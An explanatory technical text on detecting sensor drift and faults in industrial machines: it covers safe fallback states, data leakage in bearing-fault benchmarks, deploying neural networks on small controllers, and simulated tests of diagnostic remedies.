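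A second sensor is therefore only partly independent if it has the same make, position and calibration schedule as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different algorithms or kinds of sensor have fewer failure modes in common. In the exchanger, a better choice for the trip would be a thermometer that works on a different principle, sits further along the pipe and is calibrated by a different team. The second sensor is also useful before anything goes wrong. It reads 84 °C while the control thermometer reads 80 °C, and a program can call a technician to check both whenever they differ by more than 2 °C.

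If the error has a known upper bound, the designer can include it in the setting. With a possible bias of 4 °C in either direction, the calculation for the exchanger becomes

95 − 3 − 2 − 4 = 86 °C

If the error is at most 4 °C, a reading of 86 °C means a true temperature of at most 90 °C, and a trip set at 86 °C is still 6 °C above the normal reading. With a bound of 10 °C, the setting would fall to 80 °C and the trip would act during normal operation. A thermometer that drifts by 0.5 °C a month uses up a 4 °C margin in eight months, so the margin works only if someone calibrates the thermometer more often than that. A 90 per cent conformal range can't serve as the bound, because one reading in ten may lie outside it even when all its assumptions hold.

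### The safe state may not be a stop

For the exchanger, closing the steam valve is a sensible fallback. For the reactor's cooling pump, starting the spare pump and confirming its flow before stopping the damaged one is safer than an immediate stop. If there is no spare, the program can keep the damaged pump running while it reduces the reactor's heat, even if that ruins the bearing.

*Nitrogen Precooling Heat Exchanger replacement and control system upgrade in Superfluid Cryoplant* (2023) describes a plant where the protective action redirects the flow. Helium passes through a heat exchanger cooled by liquid nitrogen, and if the helium arrives too cold, the nitrogen could freeze. After the original exchanger was damaged, the engineers concluded that replacing it would not be enough to prevent another accident. They added a controller that sends part of the helium around the exchanger. It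 opens one valve as it closes another, so their openings always add up to 100 per cent and the helium always has a path. If the helium at the inlet falls below 76 K, an interlock activates a bypass.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Sha's example of a fallback in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary controller is based on the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

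CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise note that each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures, so a vendor can't choose one safe state for every customer. The choice is hardest when the suspect machine is part of the fallback. If the reactor's fallback controller responds to high temperature by turning cooling up to full, it depends on the pump that, according to the health estimate, is likely to fail. The controller's guarantee assumed that the pump would work. The designer then has to give the fallback another way to cool the reactor, or make the program reduce the reactor's heat while the pump still runs.

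## Laboratory tests and why many overstate accuracy

Few plants have enough failures to test a health monitor, so researchers damage bearings on purpose and record them on a test rig. Many published tests on these recordings report accuracies close to 100 per cent. Most of these tests use recordings of the same bearing for both training and testing, so a model can score well by recognising the bearing instead of the fault.

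### Three public datasets

The most widely used recordings come from Case Western Reserve University, whose rig is a 2-horsepower electric motor with a bearing at each end. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how the dataset's makers used electric sparks to erode a single pit, 0.18 to 0.71 mm across, into the inner ring, outer ring or a ball of each damaged bearing. They recorded each of these bearings for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. The dataset has one damaged bearing for each combination of fault type, pit size and end of the motor, and only one pair of healthy bearings.

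Paderborn University recorded 32 bearings from several manufacturers. Six were healthy, 12 had artificial damage, and 14 had worn out in accelerated lifetime tests. The university ran each bearing under four combinations of speed, torque and radial force, and recorded it 20 times under each combination. The University of Ottawa used 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types, and recorded each one when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. It made all 60 recordings at the same load and speed.

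Researchers usually cut recordings into short segments and count each segment as an example, which makes a dataset look larger than it is. *BearingNAS* (2026), which designs neural networks for chips with 4 to 6 KiB of working memory, takes 200 segments of 512 samples for each of ten classes from the Case Western Reserve data. At 12,000 samples per second, a segment lasts 43 milliseconds, so 200 of them fit into one ten-second recording. The 2,000 segments may come from only about ten bearings.

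### What each split tests

Researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. How they split the data determines what the test score measures.

A random split assigns segments of recordings to the training and test sets by chance, so a test segment may directly follow a training segment from the same recording. A high score then shows that the model recognises more segments from recordings it was trained on.

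A condition-wise split reserves one load or speed for the test, which tests the model under a condition it was not trained on. But the rig ran the same damaged bearing at every load, so that bearing appears in both the training and test data. Small peculiarities in the shape of the bearing and its pit may show up in the vibration at any load.

A bearing-wise split puts all recordings of a bearing in either the training set or the test set. It tests whether the model can diagnose a bearing that was not in its training data.

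The right way to split recordings into training and test sets depends on the model's job. A normal-behaviour model trained on one motor will go on monitoring that motor, so a fair test can use the same bearing, as long as the test recordings come later than the training recordings. A fault classifier needs a bearing-wise test, with no bearing in both sets, because the plant has scrapped the damaged bearings used for training and every fault in service will be in another bearing.

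Testing a fault classifier with random or condition-wise splits therefore causes data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its score. Vieira and colleagues add that a bearing shared between the training and test data inflates the score only if its label stays the same. If the bearing is healthy in training and damaged in the test, recognising it points the model towards the wrong answer and makes the test harder.

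Leakage is difficult to avoid with the Case Western Reserve data because they include only one pair of healthy bearings, so any split of the healthy recordings puts the same bearings in both the training and test sets. Rosa and colleagues solved this by dropping the "healthy" class. They trained a yes-or-no detector for each fault type, used the other fault types as the "no" examples, and kept all healthy recordings for the test set.

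Leakage can also occur when the data is split by bearing. The healthy Case Western Reserve recordings exist only at 48,000 samples per second, and researchers who work at 12,000 have to convert them. If the conversion leaves a trace in the signal, a model could learn to recognise the trace instead of the healthy bearing. Developers can also leak information by scaling the data with averages from the whole dataset, or by trying many models and reporting the one with the best test score.

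### A simulation with a known ceiling

To show how far leakage can inflate a score, Vieira and colleagues simulated a case in which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. It had 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. Three features carried information about the fault. They averaged 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for faulty ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features, one for each bearing, only identified the bearing, and each averaged 8 for its own bearing.

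The best honest method takes the mean of the three fault features and calls the bearing faulty if the mean exceeds 0.75, halfway between the two averages. The mean of three features has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold lies 1.30 standard deviations from either average. The highest possible accuracy is then

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = Φ(1.30) = 90.30 per cent

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than x standard deviations above its average.

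Both models scored above this ceiling when the test samples came from the training bearings. A feature that averages 8 for one bearing identifies that bearing almost with certainty, so a model can repeat the label the bearing had in training, which it can't do for a new bearing.

The leaked test would also have led a developer to choose the worse model. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, scored higher than a decision tree on that test, but the tree was more accurate on unseen bearings whenever training included at least four bearings. With more training bearings, scores on unseen bearings rose and the leaked test overstated accuracy by less, probably because the models came to rely more on the fault features.

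### One model, several test sets

Earlier comparisons on real data had found large drops in accuracy. According to Rosa and colleagues, when Hendriks and colleagues (2022) split the Case Western Reserve data by pit size instead of load, a neural network's accuracy fell from 95 to 53 per cent. *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simple statistical classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8 per cent with a random split to 69.5 per cent with one that separates damaged bearings.

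These drops don't prove that leakage was the cause. Moving bearings out of the training set also leaves the model with fewer bearings to learn from, which would lower its score anyway. Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by training a network once per split and changing only the test set. For each dataset they withheld some material from the training bearings, then tested the finished network on that material and on new bearings:

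- For Ottawa, they withheld the last 20 per cent of each training recording and all recordings of severe damage.
- For Paderborn, they withheld one of the four running conditions, 5 of the 20 repeat recordings and the last quarter of each remaining recording.
- For Case Western Reserve, they trained on one pit size at one load and withheld the last 20 per cent of each recording. The other loads served as the new condition, and the other pit sizes supplied the new bearings.

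The table gives the average AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance. The first figure in each cell is for a network given the raw vibration signal, and the second is for one given the signal's frequency spectrum.

| Test material | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 91.8 / 74.8 | 53.2 / 53.3 | 66.4 / 62.4 |
| Training bearings, new condition or severity | 94.2 / 81.2 | 85.9 / 92.4 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
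| Training bearings, repeat recording | not tested | 98.3 / 99.9 | not tested |
| Withheld end of the training recordings | 99.2 / 90.1 | 98.2 / 100.0 | 99.8 / 99.9 |

On the Paderborn data, the same network was almost perfect on bearings included in its training data and close to chance on new ones. It did well on the training bearings even at a speed and load absent from training, so splitting the data by operating condition is a poor substitute for splitting it by bearing.

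The inflation was smaller on the Ottawa data, probably in part because every Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and damaged, so a model can't tell whether a bearing is damaged just by recognising it. The test was also milder, because the researchers replaced only the recordings of severe damage in the test set.

The Case Western Reserve result is harder to interpret because each new bearing also has a new pit size. Some of the drop from nearly 100 to about 65 per cent could come from the unfamiliar size. The dataset has no second bearing with the same fault, so nobody can separate the effect of the new size from that of the new bearing.

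### More bearings or more recordings

The Paderborn tests used 1,360 recordings and the Ottawa tests only 60, yet the networks did far better on new Ottawa bearings. Vieira and colleagues suspected that the variety of bearings mattered more than the amount of data. To check this, they trained networks on one, two, three or four of the five Ottawa bearings for each fault type and kept the number of training samples about the same. The average score on unseen bearings rose with the number of training bearings, and it also rose steadily on the Paderborn data. A smaller comparison on the Case Western Reserve data was consistent with these results.

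A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore prioritize damaging more bearings over recording the same ones for longer. But it can't test a model on the bearings it used for training. In the main Ottawa test, up to 240 segments came from 24 recordings of eight bearings, and segments from the same recording got very similar scores, so the test set provided much less evidence than 240 separate cases would.

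For that reason, the researchers tuned the network's settings on some splits, then repeated the main test on 100 others. They acknowledge that the same bearings could still appear in both stages, so the scores may still be slightly too high.

### How common the flaw is

Vieira and colleagues added an audit of recent papers to their 2025 study in 2026. They searched the journal *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing* for 2025 papers on bearing diagnosis with machine learning and found 195. They randomly chose ten of these that trained and tested on a single dataset, then added eight from other journals. Eight of the 18 papers used a random split, nine used a condition-wise split and one didn't describe its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores of 97 per cent or more, including five that reported 100 per cent.

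They also cite earlier audits with similar findings. Wheat and colleagues (2024) found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. Rauber and colleagues (2021) and Varejão and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies from 2008 to 2020 and found designs open to this bias in nearly all of them, including 40 of the 41 that used the Case Western Reserve data.

The 2025 sample is small, and eight of its papers were not chosen at random. The audits also count flawed splits but don't measure how much each one inflated a score. Some of the models may work well on new bearings, but the published tests can't show whether they do.

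Critics of the usual splits disagree about how to fix them. Varejão and colleagues recommend condition-wise splits, which still leak the bearing's identity. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting by fault size. This works if each bearing has one fault size, as in the Case Western Reserve data, but fails on the Ottawa data, where each damaged bearing has two.

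*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) offers six fixed tests on the Case Western Reserve and Paderborn data that never divide a recording between training and test data. Some tests were so easy that models had almost no room to improve, while others were much harder. Neural networks' results could also change with their random starting weights, so a single training run is weak evidence.

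### Strong results that Vieira's team could not repeat

Some researchers have reported high scores on the Paderborn data even though they apparently kept the training and test bearings separate. Lessmeier and colleagues (2016), who published the dataset, reported an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. Wang, Li, Jia and colleagues (2021 and 2023) also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues found the descriptions of these splits clear but could not reproduce the results. Their own best average AUROC on new Paderborn bearings was about 80 per cent.

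The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because accuracy and AUROC measure different things. The models may also have received different inputs. The 2016 paper's title mentions motor current and the 2021 paper's title mentions "multimodal data", whereas Vieira and colleagues used only vibration. They also included two bearings that the original benchmark had left out.

Chance could also explain part of the gap. The best Paderborn scores had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between splits, so a single favourable split could score close to 100 per cent. None of this shows that the earlier results are wrong. An independent team could settle this by running both methods on the same bearings and the same large number of splits.

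### A neural network on a small controller

All these tests ran models on ordinary computers. A controller has less memory and a fixed cycle, which can cause other errors. Mennilli, Mazza and Mura (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning for Predictive Maintenance on Resource-Constrained PLCs*, ran a neural network on the Opta, a small PLC that the company Finder developed with Arduino. The network estimated the speed of a motor-driven shaft from its sound. The researchers chose speed because they could easily check the answer. The network did not detect faults, but they present the work as a first step towards fault detection.

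The controller records 1.64 seconds of sound from a microphone at 5,000 samples per second and converts it into a spectrogram, a grid that shows the strength of each frequency over time. Three layers of the network detect patterns in the grid, and two further layers combine these into an estimate of speed. After compression, the model took up 1,029 kB, which left just enough room for the rest of the program. The software used about 85 per cent of the working memory.

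The average error was 28.7 revolutions per minute in the test before installation and 42.1 on the controller, where most of the estimates were too high. At 200 revolutions per minute, the slowest speed in the experiment, the average error was 56, more than a quarter of the true value. The researchers accept that these errors rule out uses that need a precise speed.

Finding a bearing fault is one such use. In the earlier example of a nine-ball bearing, the outer-race defect frequency is 3.6 times the shaft's rotation rate. An error of 42 revolutions per minute is 0.7 Hz, so software that relied on the estimate would look for the defect's peak about 2.5 Hz from its true frequency. A one-second recording can separate frequencies 1 Hz apart, so the software could easily miss the peak.

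The study doesn't establish why the error grew on the controller. The team had randomly split 1,350 recordings from one rig between training and testing, so the original test may have been too easy. Compression may also have added error, and the background noise may have changed. To separate the effect of compression from the other two, the team could run the compressed model on the original test recordings, where any extra error would come from compression.

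### Missed deadlines

Mennilli and colleagues don't report how long the network takes to calculate a result, so the study doesn't show how much time it would add to a control cycle. The recording alone lasts far longer than an ordinary cycle, so the control program can't wait for a result and the model has to run in the background.

A faster model can still miss a deadline occasionally. Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026), in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, timed a random forest that predicts failures in simulated aircraft engines. Over 200 readings, the calculation took 0.09 milliseconds on average and finished within 0.10 milliseconds 95 per cent of the time. The slowest took 2.84 milliseconds, which would overrun a 1-millisecond cycle.

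Two hundred readings are also too few to find the worst case reliably. If one calculation in 1,000 overran its time limit, a test of 200 would miss it 82 per cent of the time. A controller that ran the model every 10 milliseconds would then overrun about 8,600 times a day.

The timing comes from a virtual server in an Amazon data centre that stood in for a factory computer. It covers only the model's calculation, not scaling the inputs or passing messages. Boadu and colleagues claim that local calculation is 256 times faster than using the cloud, but their cloud figure is only the time the cloud service took to acknowledge a message, without running a model.

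### Stale outputs

The Opta software averages its estimates over ten seconds to reduce the effect of noise, so a result can arrive on time but be out of date. If the shaft suddenly slows from 1,500 to 500 revolutions per minute, the average five seconds later is about 1,000, a speed the shaft never held.

A lost connection can cause a longer delay. In the design by Boadu and colleagues, software stores messages during an outage and sends them in order afterwards, so an hour-old alert could look new. Each alert includes the time of the reading, so a receiving program can reject old alerts if it has been written to check the time. The team planned a five-minute disconnection test but had not run it.

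If the model stops running, its last output may stay in the controller's memory. A fault probability of 3 per cent then looks just as reassuring a week later. A common safeguard is a counter that increases with every new result. If the counter stops, the control program ignores the estimate and reports that the monitor has failed.

### Numerical precision

Computers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers. To make theirs fit, Mennilli and colleagues converted its internal values to 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. The software translates between them with

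value = scale × (integer − offset)

and chooses the scale and offset from a sample of typical data. Anything outside the range of the sample gets the nearest value inside it.

Using sample data to set the range of values a compressed model can represent is risky in a health monitor because faults produce unusual values. Suppose a model can represent 256 values, and the developer sets their range using healthy machines, whose vibration runs from 0 to 5 mm/s. The values are then about 0.02 mm/s apart, which is fine enough, but a failing bearing at 12 mm/s registers as 5 mm/s. If the developer widens the range to 100 mm/s to include rare shocks, the values are 0.4 mm/s apart, and rounding will usually hide an early rise of 0.1 mm/s. The sample should therefore include faults, and the developer should test the compressed model as well as the original.

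Mennilli and colleagues used their test recordings as the sample. This is a mild form of leakage because the test data influence the model on the controller. A separate set of recordings would prevent it.

### Preprocessing that does not match

A model also gives wrong answers if the controller prepares the data differently from the training software. Boadu and colleagues scale each reading by subtracting the training average and dividing by the training standard deviation. They store the average and standard deviation in a separate file and install it with the model.

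Suppose a model learned from temperatures with an average of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. A reading of 70 °C is scaled to +2, or two standard deviations above average, which is unusually hot. If a technician installs this model but leaves in place an older scaling file with an average of 68 °C and the same standard deviation, the reading is scaled to +0.4 and looks normal. The program reports no error because +0.4 is a valid input.

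A wrong sampling rate has a similar effect. If the software is set for 5,000 samples per second but the controller takes 4,800, a vibration at 108 Hz appears at 112.5 Hz. The Opta team largely avoided such mismatches by recording the training sounds and calculating their spectrograms on the controller itself. Other developers can store a few recordings with known results and replay them on the controller after every update. If the outputs differ by more than the expected rounding error, something has changed between training and installation.

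### What a rig cannot show

Laboratory damage differs from natural wear. Lessmeier and colleagues found that models trained on Paderborn's artificially damaged bearings performed poorly on bearings that had worn out in lifetime tests. Vieira and colleagues therefore left the artificial damage out of their experiments. Lifetime tests are more realistic, but they compress the wear into a short period, often by overloading the bearing. In a plant, corrosion or dirty grease may damage a bearing over years, and the signs may develop in a different order.

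The recordings are also too short to contain sensor drift. All 60 Ottawa recordings together last ten minutes, while the pressure gauge in the earlier example took about half a year to drift by 0.3 bar. Researchers who want to study drift have to add it artificially.

A rig also does not reproduce a plant's mix of duties. The Ottawa bearings ran at one speed and load, and the other two datasets have four conditions each. A pump in service starts, stops, runs at part load and picks up vibration from the machines around it. Even if a rig included all these duties, its average score would depend on how often each one occurred. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent at three loads and 9 per cent at a fourth. A rig that tests all four equally will give an average of 3 per cent, but a plant that runs at the fourth load 80 per cent of the time will have a rate of 7.4 per cent.

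## Tests with drifting sensors, new conditions and unknown faults

Researchers can add drift to recorded or simulated sensor readings. Because they know when each error began and how large it was, they can count the faults a monitor misses. Other tests give a trained model readings from a speed, load or type of fault that its training data did not contain.

### Calibration checks in nuclear plants

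The nuclear industry was an early user of learned models for finding drifting sensors. Technicians calibrate many of a plant's sensors on a fixed schedule, often during refuelling shutdowns, but many turn out to need no adjustment. A model that predicts each sensor's reading from the others could show which sensors need adjustment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the general idea in 2000, but listed 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to use it.

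Spillover between sensors, the smearing described earlier, was one of the main technical problems. The share of a drift that reappears in the sensor's own prediction, its auto-sensitivity, is missing from the residual, so

smallest detectable drift = alarm limit / (1 − auto-sensitivity)

Suppose the alarm limit is 1 per cent of the sensor's range. With an auto-sensitivity of 0.3, the drifting sensor's alarm sounds when the drift reaches 1.4 per cent, but with 0.8 it sounds only at 5 per cent. If half of the drift carries over into the prediction for a healthy sensor, that sensor's residual reaches the limit when the drift is 2 per cent. At the higher auto-sensitivity, the healthy sensor's alarm therefore sounds first.

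Progress towards routine use was slow. In 2021 the Commission accepted a method from the company Analysis and Measurement Services for extending the calibration intervals of pressure transmitters.

### Detecting a drift and identifying its cause

A monitor can detect a drift quickly but misidentify its cause. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) tested software that applies classical statistical tests to one signal and sets its thresholds from the signal's first 600 readings. After an alarm, the software classifies the cause as a process change, a sensor failure or data corruption in transit. Klymenko simulated a tank and a heated vessel, with one reading per second, and added 2,942 disturbances of 13 kinds.

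The software detected 96.3 per cent of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised 0.22 false alarms an hour, or about five a day. But of the 207 sensor drifts it detected, it attributed only two to the sensor and classified 176 as process changes. When Klymenko added a second sensor that measured how fast the true level or temperature was changing, the software attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts correctly. The simulated faults never affected this second sensor, so attribution in a plant will probably be somewhat less accurate.

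Sudden sensor errors are easier to attribute, because a pump can fill a tank only at a limited rate, and a reading that jumps faster than that must be wrong. In the simulated tank, the software correctly attributed 24 per cent of sensor errors when the reading jumped by twice the standard deviation of the noise, and 89 per cent when it jumped by four times the standard deviation. Without the rule that checks whether a change is plausibly fast, it attributed none of the jumps in the main test to the sensor.

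*Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench*, by Bolemant and Noethen, is a harder test in which simulated aircraft engines wear out while their sensors jump or drift. They made it because most public turbofan datasets contain no standard sensor faults. Dahiya and Gupta (2026) used it for a side experiment in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*. They trained models on 140 engines to predict the reading of each of 14 sensors from the other 13 and four operating variables, set the alarm threshold on 30 more, and tested on another 84.

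| Sensor error, in standard deviations of the healthy prediction error | Faulty readings | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3,133 | 5% |
| 1 to 3 | 3,752 | 9% |
| 3 to 5 | 1,491 | 76% |
| Above 5 | 2,331 | 100% |

The monitor also raised alarms on 5.1 per cent of healthy readings, so for errors below one standard deviation it did no better than chance. Overall it detected 36.9 per cent of faulty readings, but that figure depends mostly on how many small errors the test includes. A drift starts small, and if it grew by 0.1 standard deviations per flight, this monitor would rarely detect it in the first 30 flights.

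Dahiya and Gupta's main experiment, on a 12-litre diesel engine, also measured how often spillover causes the wrong sensor to be identified as faulty. They changed 5,806 readings from five sensors and compared ways of picking the faulty one. Choosing the sensor with the largest error from principal component analysis was right 63.0 per cent of the time. Scaling each sensor's prediction error by its usual size raised this to 83.6 per cent. The best method, at 88.3 per cent, estimated what a suspected sensor should have read, inserted that value, and checked whether the prediction of a different sensor improved. But when the complete procedure combined evidence from 20 operating points, this method was hardly better than the scaled errors.

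A model that fits healthy data better may be worse at finding the faulty sensor. An ensemble of randomised decision trees explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the healthy diesel readings and identified the correct sensor 78.2 per cent of the time. A simple polynomial model explained 99.1 per cent of the variance but identified the correct sensor 92.6 per cent of the time.

### How injected drift differs from real drift

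Klymenko's drifts lasted between 100 and 300 seconds. The slowest shifted the reading of the heated vessel's thermometer by 0.002 °C a second, or 7.2 °C an hour. The thermometer in the earlier heat-exchanger example drifted about 10,000 times more slowly, by 0.5 °C in a month.

This difference affects the result, because the software compares each reading with a running estimate that follows the signal. With the published settings, the estimate moves about 4.4 per cent of the way towards each new reading. By the formula for an adaptive baseline, the slowest injected drift, 0.02 noise standard deviations per second, leaves a residual of

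0.02 / 0.044 = 0.45 standard deviations

The more sensitive of the software's two tests for a changed level ignores deviations up to 0.5. This makes the slowest drifts tested hard to detect, and a drift that takes months would leave almost no residual. Consistent with this, 55 of the 61 disturbances that no detector reacted to were drifts or slow process changes. The 96.3 per cent detection rate is therefore very weak evidence that the software would detect a sensor drifting over a year.

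Real background signals also make the task harder. When Klymenko added the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from a water-circulation rig, detection fell to 80.8 per cent and false alarms rose to 3.6 an hour for each signal. The software then monitored eight sensors on the rig while experimenters manipulated its valves and pumps. It detected 32 of the 33 experiments, typically within 15 seconds, but raised 46 false alarms an hour. A much simpler test, which flags readings far from the recent average, detected all 33 and raised 11 false alarms an hour, but typically took 35 seconds. Klymenko accepts that the software raises alarms too often for unattended use.

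Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, produced a well-known long record of measured drift by exposing 16 metal-oxide gas sensors to six gases over 36 months. A classifier trained on the early months becomes much less reliable on the later ones. These sensors aged together, and ageing can change a sensor's sensitivity as well as its baseline. Klymenko and the turbofan test instead shifted one sensor and left the others accurate, which probably makes the task easier because the accurate sensors provide a reference.

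The diesel experiment suggests that changes in sensitivity, which produce scaling errors, are also harder to diagnose. In one run, Dahiya and Gupta's method raised an alarm for 99.7 per cent of the cases with an added offset but only 56.3 per cent of those with a scaling error. The sizes of the two kinds of error are not directly comparable, so some of the gap may come from the sizes chosen. The gas-sensor record is evidence of how sensors age, but those sensors were not monitoring a machine. A test of a health monitor would need a similar record from a plant.

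### New speeds, loads and operating modes

Dahiya and Gupta had measurements from 217 combinations of engine speed and torque, covering 21 speeds. They trained on 18 speeds and tested on the other three, repeating this until every speed had been tested. In an earlier comparison, they split the measurements at random, so the same speeds could appear in both training and testing.

| Test | Healthy groups with an alarm | Faulty groups with an alarm |
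|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Unfamiliar speeds | 10.7% | 79.5% |

Each group contains 20 operating points. The new speeds hardly affected detection, but they caused false alarms that the random split had not revealed.

The false alarms were also concentrated in two tests, which the average does not show. In the main experiment, the system wrongly diagnosed a fault in 169 of 2,520 healthy groups, or 6.7 per cent. All 169 came from one set of three speeds, in two of the three repetitions. If the groups were spread evenly over the tests, the system misdiagnosed about 70 per cent of the healthy groups in those two, which would make it useless on an engine that often ran at those speeds.

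Researchers commonly run tests for chemical plants on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with a reactor and separation equipment. *Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation* (2025) uses it to simulate 16 health states in six operating modes. Each simulation lasts 100 hours, with a reading every three minutes and a fault from hour 30. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) also tests detectors across the plant's modes, and warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another.

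One of the Tennessee Eastman faults is a slow drift in the reaction kinetics. This is a real change in the process, so detecting it doesn't show that a monitor can find a drifting sensor.

Simulated turbofan engines make it possible to separate a new operating condition from a new fault. *C-MAPSS*, a widely used set of simulations, has four parts, which *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists as follows:

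| Part | Operating conditions | Fault modes |
|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 |

When a model trained on FD001 is tested on FD002, only the operating conditions are new. The fault modes also change if the test uses FD004, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change.

Recordings that should be alike can differ. In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) applied six methods to two bearing datasets and found that accuracy could fall by more than 40 per cent depending on how they split the data. They traced this to a previously unknown shift between recordings, beyond the usual differences in part, load and sensor position. A cross-condition test may therefore include unintended changes as well as the intended ones.

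### Faults that the model has not learned

A classifier trained on five kinds of fault can diagnose only those five, so if a sixth kind occurs, the safest result is no diagnosis. Dahiya and Gupta tried to allow for this with a second model, which estimates whether each diagnosis is correct and withholds the doubtful ones. They trained the classifier on offsets, scaling errors, noise, intermittent zeros and capped readings, then tested it on three other faults: offsets that vary with the engine's load, readings stuck at one value, and offsets in two sensors at once.

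The monitor raised an alarm in all 3,150 groups for each new fault. However, it misdiagnosed 98.5 per cent of the load-dependent offsets, 90.2 per cent of the stuck readings and 98.2 per cent of the double faults as familiar faults. It withheld a diagnosis for the rest.

The system's alarm comes from models of healthy readings, so it needs no examples of faults. The model that withholds diagnoses, however, learned from right and wrong diagnoses of familiar faults and had no examples of unfamiliar ones. A plant could therefore send a technician to look when the alarm goes off, but should not order a part based on the diagnosis. The alarm rate probably overstates how well the system detects faults, because the faults in this test were large enough to trigger an alarm in every group.

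A check they used in another experiment may be better. They added offsets to two sensors, identified one of them as faulty, replaced its reading with an estimate, and checked whether the readings still disagreed. Substantial disagreement remained in 99.9 per cent of cases with two faults, compared with 15.2 per cent of healthy cases. If correcting the suspected sensor does not make the readings consistent, the diagnosis is incomplete. The experiment covered only one size of offset and did not hold back any engine speeds, so the check still needs a trial under new conditions.

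### When the estimate controls something

Very few tests use a learned health estimate to control a machine while a sensor drifts. The closest examples each leave out part of this setup.

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) tests a closed loop with a drifting sensor but no learned model. It simulates ventilation in 20 rooms or zones for 30 days. A program increases the ventilation when a carbon dioxide sensor reads 1,000 parts per million or more, and the sensor's error drifts randomly by about 6 parts per million a day. The study compares this program with an ideal controller that uses the true concentration.

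The program and the ideal controller chose differently 2.59 per cent of the time with ordinary drift and 7.00 per cent of the time with eight times as much drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

Sensor errors could do little harm in this simulation. A small error changes the decision only when the true concentration is near the limit, where a slightly early or late response matters little. The errors also caused about as many unnecessary increases in ventilation as missed ones. Even the ideal controller left the concentration above the limit 41.3 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent when the program never increased the ventilation.

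Ait Ziane and colleagues found the opposite in an electrolyser, where the controller turned the whole sensor error into an error in the true current. The harm from a sensor error therefore depends on the control program, and the mild result from the building may not apply to a loop that follows a setpoint.

Saad Saoud also tested a common remedy for faulty readings, using the median of the last three. This raised the share of wrong decisions under ordinary drift from 2.59 to 6.31 per cent, probably because the sensors report only every 15 minutes and the median responds late when the concentration changes. The median would also not correct a steady drift, which affects all three readings.

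In *OperAItor*, estimates lead to actions on a simulated chemical plant. Principal component analysis detects abnormal operation, other software diagnoses the fault, and language models choose an action, such as starting a standby pump. Without the language models, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models, between five and eight scenarios ended in a stop when each action was checked before it was carried out.

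The choice of check mattered most for the smallest language model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules checked its actions, and 15 when a language model judged them. Another kind of check simulated each action first, using the same model as the simulated plant. That check would probably do worse on a real plant, which would differ from its model. The counts combine many kinds of fault, so they don't show how well the system handles a drifting sensor.

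*Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) reports a test with a real reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. The controller estimated the wheel's health as it ran. The estimate approached the true value despite noisy readings at low speed, and each calculation took about 4 of the available 100 milliseconds. Unlike drift, random noise tends to average out over many readings, so the result doesn't show how well the controller would handle a drifting sensor.

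### What the remedies achieve

Recalibration removes a sensor's error, but someone has to know which sensor needs it. Software remedies are meant to limit the harm until the sensor is recalibrated. The table lists each remedy's measured effect and how much the faults in the test differed from those used to develop the remedy.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Faults in development and in the test |
|---|---|---|
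| Replace only the fuel readings identified as faulty | Error in calculated carbon dioxide fell by 83.8% | Same types, different sizes |
| Replace a turbofan reading after an alarm | Total error in the replaced readings fell by 83.3%, though 2.5% got worse | Models fitted to healthy readings |
| Withhold doubtful diagnoses | Correct for 72.6% of all groups without withholding, and for 94.6% of the diagnoses given with it | Same types |
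| Train a forecasting model on faulty inputs | Helped consistently on road traffic, but not on a wind turbine | Different types |

Dahiya and Gupta obtained the fuel result on a diesel engine. Their software estimates what the fuel sensor should read from the engine's speed, torque and five other sensors. It replaces the reading with this estimate only if there is an alarm, the speed and torque are familiar, and a faulty fuel sensor is clearly the best explanation. It corrected 7,803 of the 11,591 faulty fuel readings without making any of them worse, and left all 82,804 healthy ones unchanged.

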